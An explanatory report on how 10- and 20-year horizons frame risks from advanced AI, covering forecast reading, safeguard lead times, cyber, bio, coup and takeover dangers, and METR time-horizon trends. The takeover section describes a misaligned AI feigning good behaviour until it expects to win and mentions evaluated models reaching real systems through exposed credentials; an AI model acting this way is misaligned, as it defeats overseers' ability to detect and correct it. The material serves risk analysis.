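# The 10-year and 20-year risk horizons for advanced AI, and how uncertain timelines change safety priorities

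## What are the 10-year and 20-year risk horizons?

A risk horizon is the period over which someone assesses a danger. Counting from December 2026, the 10-year horizon for advanced AI runs to the end of 2036 and the 20-year horizon to the end of 2046. The dangers include people using AI for attacks they could not carry out without it, and AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Researchers disagree about how likely such catastrophes are and when AI will be capable enough to cause them. The timing matters because some safeguards take months to put in place and others take decades.

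The 20-year horizon includes the first 10 years, so the probability of a catastrophe within 20 years is at least as high as the probability within 10. To compare separate periods, we can call it early arrival if AI reaches a stated level by the end of 2036, and late arrival if it reaches that level between 2037 and 2046.

### What has to arrive

An arrival date is the year in which AI first meets a stated threshold. The best-known threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, but more precise definitions vary. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan for a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a higher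 bar by requiring AGI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Legal work at the level of the best lawyer in a hundred would meet the first standard but might fall well short of the second. Two people who expect the same pace of AI progress could therefore name different years for AGI.

Some writers avoid the term "AGI" for this reason. The philosopher Toby Ord defends it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) by comparing it to a cloud that hikers are climbing towards. The hikers can't say exactly when haze becomes cloud, but the idea of being "inside the cloud" was useful when they planned their route from the valley. It becomes less useful as they get closer. Ord thought the boundary was already unclear in early 2026, and pointed to an article in *Nature* arguing that existing systems should count as AGI.

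Transformative AI is a threshold about effects. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. There Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version gave three ways to qualify:

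- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a change;
- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-based technology that drives such a change directly.

A system could pass one of these tests while lacking many human abilities, because Karnofsky wanted the definition to include AI that transforms the world through a few domains.

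Ord's slightly different version is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord chose this threshold for planning, because plans that produce results before it is reached can do so in a recognisable world, while later ones are likely to be seriously disrupted.

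A narrower milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good at AI research that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this milestone because companies could use such a system to build its successors, which might speed up progress sharply.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It may be fast (months) or slow (years). In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a closely related gap, between AGI and an AI that, given its own laboratories and factories, could fit a century of technological progress into one year. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under two years, 50% under ten and 75% under fifty. On those estimates, if AGI arrived in 2030, the far stronger system could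 still easily arrive in the 2040s, or after both horizons have ended. The question of when AI will arrive therefore has at least two answers, and the timing of any danger that requires the stronger system depends on the later one.

### A horizon is not a forecast

A 10-year risk is one that could occur by the end of 2036. Someone can call something a 10-year risk without expecting it to happen by then, or at all.

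Emergency planners routinely work this way. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines likelihood as the chance that something happens within a set period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious acts, such as cyberattacks, because those threats can change much more quickly. The government puts a pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5–25% and ranks it among the country's most significant risks, even though it probably won't happen in that period. Planners then prepare for a bad but plausible version of each event. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) describes its own scenarios of this kind as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". The government classes AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it by a different method.

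The length of the horizon can change which dangers look important. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,300 experts about risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th on the outlook to 2028 and 5th on the outlook to 2036, the largest rise of any risk in the survey. A two-year planning cycle would therefore miss much of the concern. The survey measures perceptions, and the category covers labour markets as well as global security, so it gives no probability of catastrophe.

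Ord's timeline shows how a horizon differs from a forecast. A timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over arrival dates, though people often use the word for a single year. Ord's central date for transformative AI is 2038, just outside the 10-year horizon. In a later interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord still would not rule out arrival within nine months. Someone with that timeline should count AI takeover as a 10-year risk, even while thinking it somewhat more likely than not that the necessary AI will arrive after those 10 years.

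### How to read a skewed forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a leading proponent of early dates, published a forecast in early 2026 that shows why a single year is a poor summary. The forecast was about when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave a probability distribution, which divides 100% of probability among the possible years, with more on the years Kokotajlo thought likelier.

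Forethought reports that the mode of Kokotajlo's forecast, the single most likely year of arrival, was 2028. The probability was spread over many years, so he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The early end of the interval is three years before the median, and the late end is at least twenty years after it. This asymmetry is called right skew. Arrival dates tend to have it because AI that has not arrived yet can't arrive in the past, but there is no limit to how late it might arrive. In a right-skewed forecast of this kind, the mode, or single most likely date, is earlier than the median, and a long, thin tail extends to much later dates.

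Ord also divided Kokotajlo's probability by US presidential terms. The running total in the last column is simple addition.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | – |

The third term ends within weeks of the 10-year horizon, so this forecast put about 76% inside that horizon and 24% beyond it. The chance of arrival did not reach 90% until after 2050, so less than 14% fell in the years 2037 to 2046. Even this forecaster, who is well known for short timelines, therefore put more than 10% beyond both horizons.

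Confusing the mode with the median has already misled the public. Many people took the title of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years, as a prediction. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their modal year when they published the scenario and that their medians were somewhat later. Newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had pushed the date back. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Washington Post*, for one, had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so counting from 2027 made the change look about a year bigger than it was.

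Kokotajlo has since replaced the early-2026 forecast, though its numbers are still useful for learning to read a forecast. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its median dates for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, and in November Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of essentially the same milestone before 2028.

### How "soon" came to mean something else

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models how to split safety work between scenarios where AI comes soon and those where it comes later. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined "soon" as within two decades and "later" as the five or so decades after that. Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone agreed later was much more likely. Cotton-Barratt called the cut-off "somewhat arbitrary" and based it on an impression of where the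 best strategies would diverge. If AI was coming soon, people should work directly on technical problems, perhaps with simplifying assumptions about what the AI would be like. If it was coming later, there would be time to draw more people into the field, which might take decades to produce benefits.

The period that counted as "soon" in 2015 ends in 2035, about a year before today's 10-year horizon ends.

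Writing for Open Philanthropy in May 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. Karnofsky admitted that the evidence was thin. Expert surveys mostly collected off-the-cuff answers, and trends in computing power were little guide to what AI would be able to do. Karnofsky gave more weight to long conversations with three fairly junior researchers. One of them was Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. By January 2025, Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

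Karnofsky's 20-year period ends in May 2036, so a little under ten years remain. The passage of time alone should have lowered the estimate. Suppose the chance had been exactly 10%, spread evenly over the 20 years, and nobody had learned anything since. After ten years without transformative AI, the chance for the other ten would be about 5% (5 percentage points out of the remaining 95). Forecasts rose instead because AI improved much faster than most forecasters had expected.

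In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, described how the vocabulary changed as a result. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might come within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, while people with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. Toner recalled Karnofsky's post as a sign of the times because it used 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% by 2036. By 2025, many of those known for long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, a forecast that used to count as a short timeline. Ord's example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and formerly of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, which implies even odds that it arrives within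 the 20-year horizon.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that timelines had shortened mainly among people in technology circles. The reader described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them and answered "not in our lifetimes". The objection is fair about whose opinion had changed, and Toner was describing a debate among people who follow AI closely. But the story is weaker evidence about AI, since the physicists may have known little about the latest systems. The reader acknowledged this, and added that technologists may know just as little about physics.

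### Why the dates matter for action

Safeguards differ widely in lead time, which is how long a measure takes to start reducing risk once work on it begins. If every safeguard could be ready in a week, the difference between 2036 and 2046 would matter much less.

Because Shah and colleagues at DeepMind find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, they favour safety measures that developers can quickly add to the way they already train and run models. They accept that other approaches might give firmer theoretical guarantees, but those may not be ready in time. Books and institutions take longer to have an effect. Ord estimates about five years from planning a book to its having a real effect, and says that new research fields and organisations also take years to produce benefits.

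Kokotajlo's old distribution gives the chance that a measure will be ready before the AI in question arrives. If three measures all begin in January 2027 and take two, six and ten years, the chances are 72%, 37% and 24%. Going from two years to six lowers the chance by 35 percentage points, while going from six to ten lowers it by only 13, because most of the probability of arrival is in the first few years. Slow measures would be at less of a disadvantage under a flatter distribution such as Ord's. The calculation also leaves out how much good each measure would do if it were ready, and a slow measure may do far more.

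Law can be slower still. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) at the research organisation RAND, reported low expectations that the US federal government would adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk within five to ten years. The researchers thought smaller steps were possible in that time, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers. A comprehensive law that took the full ten years would pass just as the 10-year horizon ended, and could help only if the dangerous systems arrived after that.

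## Which dangers could come within 10 years, and which need longer?

All the main dangers from advanced AI could come by 2036 if AI improves fast enough. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. Biological attacks, AI takeover, a seizure of power by a small group and a war over AI each depend on conditions that could exist within a few years. The gradual loss of human influence is the most likely to take longer, because AI would first have to displace people across much of the economy and government.

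### Three ways to sort dangers

Any date given for a danger, such as 2028, 2036 or 2046, rests on a guess about when AI will be able to do something, and the guess can be years out, even though sorting by date is the simplest method and suits governments that budget by the year. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, guessed wrong about Zero Energy, a simulated company network it spent five months building as its hardest hacking test. Two OpenAI models beat it the first time the institute tried them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A plan that had assigned such attacks to the 2030s would have needed rewriting.

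Planners can avoid guessing the year a danger will arrive by deciding in advance which capabilities would make an AI dangerous, then acting when a model has them. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can do either of two things without human help: find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

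Tests can give different impressions of whether a model has reached such a threshold. The AI Security Institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both at the Critical level. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in a test on real software and hardware. These results are compatible because Zero Energy bears mostly on the second way of meeting the threshold, and Irregular's test on the first. A threshold also doesn't account for who has the model, whether they want to do harm, or how well their targets defend themselves. Some dangers, such as the gradual loss of human influence, aren't triggered by any single capability.

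The remaining option is to sort by mechanism, meaning how the harm comes about. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind use four groups:

- misuse, where a person tells the AI to cause harm;
- misalignment, where the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend;
- mistakes, where the AI does not realise that its actions will cause harm;
- structural risks, which come from how many people, organisations and AI systems interact, so that fixing any one of them would not prevent the harm.

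Grouping dangers by mechanism helps in choosing a remedy. Limiting who can use a model may stop a terrorist but does little about an AI that has its own aims. The groups overlap, though, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. We also can't infer timing from the mechanism, since misuse could happen today or in 2040.

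It makes sense to use all three. The mechanism suggests a remedy, the capability shows when people will need it, and a forecast of when that capability will arrive shows whether the remedy can be ready in time.

### How official assessments use horizons

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mostly groups risks by mechanism: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. It looks ahead only to 2030, less than half of the 10-year horizon, and treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration in AI development as all plausible.

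The World Economic Forum ranks risks over different time periods. It ranked AI 8th for 2026 but 30th on the two-year outlook, partly because it asked experts different questions. For 2026, experts chose the one risk most likely to set off a global crisis, and 4% chose AI. For the longer periods, they rated the severity of all 33 risks.

The Forum suggests that experts may have ranked AI low on the two-year list because they thought its dangers were still distant, or because they counted them under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If the second reason is right, the ranking understates concern about AI. Misinformation came 2nd on the two-year list and cyber insecurity 6th, and AI can worsen both. The survey also closed on 22 September 2025, before the hacking results of 2026. In a separate survey, the Forum asked over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about national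 risks over the next two years. Respondents in three countries ranked AI first, and those in 20 countries put it in their top five.

Security agencies use shorter horizons. The projections in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, stop at 2028. The NCSC also warned in a news release, *Cyber chief*, that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued an alert about AI's effect on hacking that said: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

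### Cyberattack

A serious AI cyberattack needs a model that can find a way into a network, an attacker who can use it without safeguards, and a target with weaknesses. Models have improved very quickly at finding a way into networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

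Zero Energy was harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

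Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the models: the institute had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error provided a head start. The result therefore shows what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model against a network that nobody was actively defending. The test did not measure the chance of success against a bank with a good security team, which is probably lower.

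Attackers may not need to get around OpenAI's safeguards if they can download a model that is nearly as good. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability. It later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that this did not show whether downloadable models would match the most recent jumps in ability. If the 2025 gap still held, a downloadable model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, would appear between May and September 2027.

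Real attacks have changed more slowly than test results. In late September 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, noted that none of the weaknesses being exploited was new and that the AI tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. So far, AI has mainly made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper. A catastrophe would probably require attackers to disable many essential services at once and keep them down. With a capable enough model, that could happen within days or weeks.

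### Biological misuse

To cause a pandemic deliberately, someone without expert training would need a model that could guide them through making a dangerous pathogen, a way past the model's safeguards, the right materials, and enough practical skill. A model can give instructions in minutes, but growing and testing a pathogen in a laboratory may take months, and experiments often fail for reasons that written advice doesn't cover. Once someone released a contagious pathogen, it could spread around the world in weeks, well before a vaccine was ready.

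According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. That result is weaker evidence than a novice succeeding, but much stronger models have come out since. Models may already give good enough advice, which would leave materials, laboratory skill and the small number of people who want to make such weapons as the main barriers. Biological misuse is therefore a risk within 10 years. In the following decade, automated laboratories could also remove much of the need for laboratory skill.

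### AI takeover

For an AI to take over, its aims must conflict with those of the people in charge of it. It must also be able to avoid correction and gain enough power, through hacking, money, persuasion or machines, to win if people resist. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. Zero Energy has since shown a large improvement in one of those abilities.

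Developers also have trouble keeping AI within test environments. Martin reported that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. This is very far from taking over the world, but a plan that relies on containing a dangerous AI needs better containment than companies had that summer.

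How quickly a takeover could follow depends on the speed of takeoff. A fast takeoff might leave little time between the first warning signs and the loss of control, while a slow one could push the danger beyond 2036. A misaligned AI that expected to lose a conflict would have a reason to behave well until it expected to win, so several years without incident would be only weak evidence of safety.

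### Seizure of power by a small group

Someone who seizes power has always needed other people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. AI that could do their jobs would weaken this protection. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that the danger is greatest when AI systems are loyal to one leader, when someone has secretly built such a loyalty into them, or when a few people have exclusive access to far better AI than anyone else.

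A perfectly obedient AI would make the danger of a coup worse, so technical work that makes AI follow instructions would not be enough to prevent one. How soon a coup becomes possible also depends on who attempts it. A head of state who already commands an army may need AI only for planning, surveillance and the most sensitive jobs, and AI could be capable of these well before 2036. A company with no army would probably need much stronger AI, or large numbers of robots. In either case, the coup itself could take days once the means were in place.

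### War over AI

A war over AI could start before anyone builds AGI. A government would only have to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival was about to gain a lasting military advantage and that attacking now was safer than waiting. The World Economic Forum thinks it conceivable that, in the next decade, countries will take open or secret military action to delay their rivals' work on quantum computers. The same motive applies at least as strongly to AI, and the largest data centres are hard to hide.

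AI could also cause a war by accident. The Forum warns that as armed forces use AI more widely, conflicts could escalate rapidly and perhaps unintentionally. For example, if two countries both used AI to recognise an attack and recommend a response, a false alarm could leave commanders with only minutes to find the error. This danger exists now because armed forces already use AI, and it grows as they rely on it more.

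### Gradual loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future without a coup, a war or an AI trying to take over. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaced people in these roles, these institutions would have less reason to look after them.

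For example, a government that gets most of its money from taxing wages has a strong interest in educated, healthy citizens with jobs. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it could neglect its citizens without losing much revenue, as some governments with large oil revenues do. The companies could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

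One objection is that people could use AI to protect themselves. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would still push people to hand over decisions. A company that kept humans in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind its enemies. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether people could coordinate to resist that pressure.

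The speed of the process depends heavily on jobs, and job forecasts differ enormously. One estimate that the Forum cites is that employers will create 170 million jobs and cut 92 million by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Another is that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years. People would still be essential to the economy in 2030 under the first estimate, and even under the second they would keep their votes and property for some time. The erosion of human influence could well be serious by 2036, but an irreversible loss seems more likely in the following decade or later.

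### Risks that build up and risks that people run once

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates state risk, which accumulates the longer we stay in a situation, from transition risk, which we incur once by passing through a change. Asteroids are a state risk, because every extra year brings another chance of an impact. Crossing a minefield is a transition risk, and Bostrom points out that running across twice as fast does not halve the danger.

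State risks and transition risks grow differently over the two horizons. Suppose, for illustration, that a state risk has a 1% chance of causing disaster each year. The chance of disaster over *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 9.6% over 10 years and 18.2% over 20. Now suppose that a transition carries a one-time 10% risk of disaster, and has a 50% chance of happening by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2046. The risk is then 5% over 10 years and 8% over 20. Postponing the transition does not make it safer unless people use the time to prepare, and any state risks continue in the meantime.

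Bostrom did not sort these six dangers, but the distinction applies to them as follows.

| Danger | Main type | State risk | Transition risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | State | Attackers can strike in any year while systems have unrepaired flaws | A much better model spreads before defenders have repaired their systems |
| Biological misuse | State | Each year, someone may have both the means and the wish | AI removes the need for laboratory skill before defences are ready |
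| AI takeover | Transition | Companies keep running powerful AI that they can't fully check | People first give important work to AI that they could not overpower |
| Seizure of power | Transition | A few people continue to control the best AI | AI first becomes able to replace soldiers and officials |
| War over AI | Both | Rivalry and false alarms continue from year to year | One country approaches a decisive lead |
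| Gradual loss of influence | Both | People lose a little more influence each year | People pass the point where they could regain it |

### Does concern about the future crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that attention to future catastrophes does damage now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

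Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI concern such a vague and distant future that nobody can check them, which helps companies attract money and avoid regulation. The argument is theoretical, with no data on how funders or regulators behave, and it is weaker for dangers that people can now test, such as hacking.

Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the distinction between "near-term" and "long-term" mixes up four separate questions: whether a problem involves existing or much more advanced AI, whether its effects come soon or later, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. An AI attack on a power grid, for example, could use existing models and happen next year, yet still be extreme. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social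 and political harms of today's AI could make other threats to humanity worse. Someone worried about dangers in 2046 might therefore have good reason to work on a problem that exists now.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

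Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The threat headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms.

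| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of threat headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI could cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI could cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likely within ten years (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likely within ten years (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
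| Impact if they happened (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing 69 hypotheses. Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. Its p-value was just above 0.05, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

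This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do, or how governments and funders respond. Even if people care about both present and future harms, funders can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The conflict is smallest in cybersecurity, where repairing old flaws protects people from today's criminals as well as from stronger AI later. It is greater for research that would help only against systems nobody has built yet.

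## What do measurements of AI progress say about arrival dates?

If the fastest trends of 2026 continue, AI will be able to do most AI research by itself in 2027 or 2028, near the start of the 10-year horizon. These trends are a poor guide to when AI will match people at everything else, because they come mostly from work that a computer can check, such as programming. The most important new evidence also concerns one company, Anthropic, which withheld much of the detail.

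### How a trend becomes a date

To predict an arrival date, a forecaster has to pick a measure of AI ability, estimate how fast it is growing and decide what level counts as arrival. They also have to allow for growth speeding up because AI helps with its own development, or slowing down because progress gets harder.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person with relevant expertise. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in minutes, but it will fail about half of such tasks.

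Twelve hours was roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait until it reaches some target is:

months to arrival = *d* × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Suppose a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, counts as arrival. That is 167 times 12 hours, or about 7.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach it about 30 months after February 2026. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and for a slower doubling time of seven months.

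| Horizon that counts as arrival | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | August 2029 | May 2032 |

Making the threshold 120 times longer delays arrival by just over two years at the faster rate and about four years at the slower one. All six dates fall within the 10-year horizon. For even the ten-year threshold to be reached after 2036, the doubling time would have to average more than a year.

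Nobody knows which row to use. One milestone that could count as arrival is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to this milestone.

Small changes in the doubling time also compound. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because AI is helping with the research, the working-year threshold moves from July 2028 to November 2027. If each takes 10% longer, because researchers have used up the easy improvements, it moves to June 2029. Under the first assumption, doubling times of 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on add up to 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite by mid-2029. Some limit would prevent that, but two forecasters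 with the same data can still reach dates decades apart if they disagree about what the limit is.

### METR's time horizon and its weaknesses

Growth on this measure has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised test in early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, once it made up a sizable share of the total.

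Forecasts of AI time horizons can easily be too low. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the uncertainty about the starting point alone equals more than a year of progress.

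METR published a new version of the test, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness in judgement seriously limits forecasts about AI research, which consists partly of deciding what is worth testing.

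The 50% success rate also overstates what the models can do reliably. At 80% reliability, METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at only 1 hour 10 minutes. If both horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon will reach a given task length about 13 months after the 50% horizon does.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR compares models with people's average times on each task, but for some long tasks it has few successful attempts or only a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler, recalculated the trend with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts an arrival date by about five months in either direction.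 METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might change the doubling time as well and that ErnestScribbler could not test.

A deeper problem is that equal multiples of task length may not be equal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth reflected less improvement than it seemed to. This can't explain the jump from five hours to twelve, because difficulty rises steadily with length in that range.

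Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where each extra unit means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, an apparently exponential improvement may come more from the test than from the AI. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by measuring an effect people care about, such as how much AI speeds up research.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

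Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

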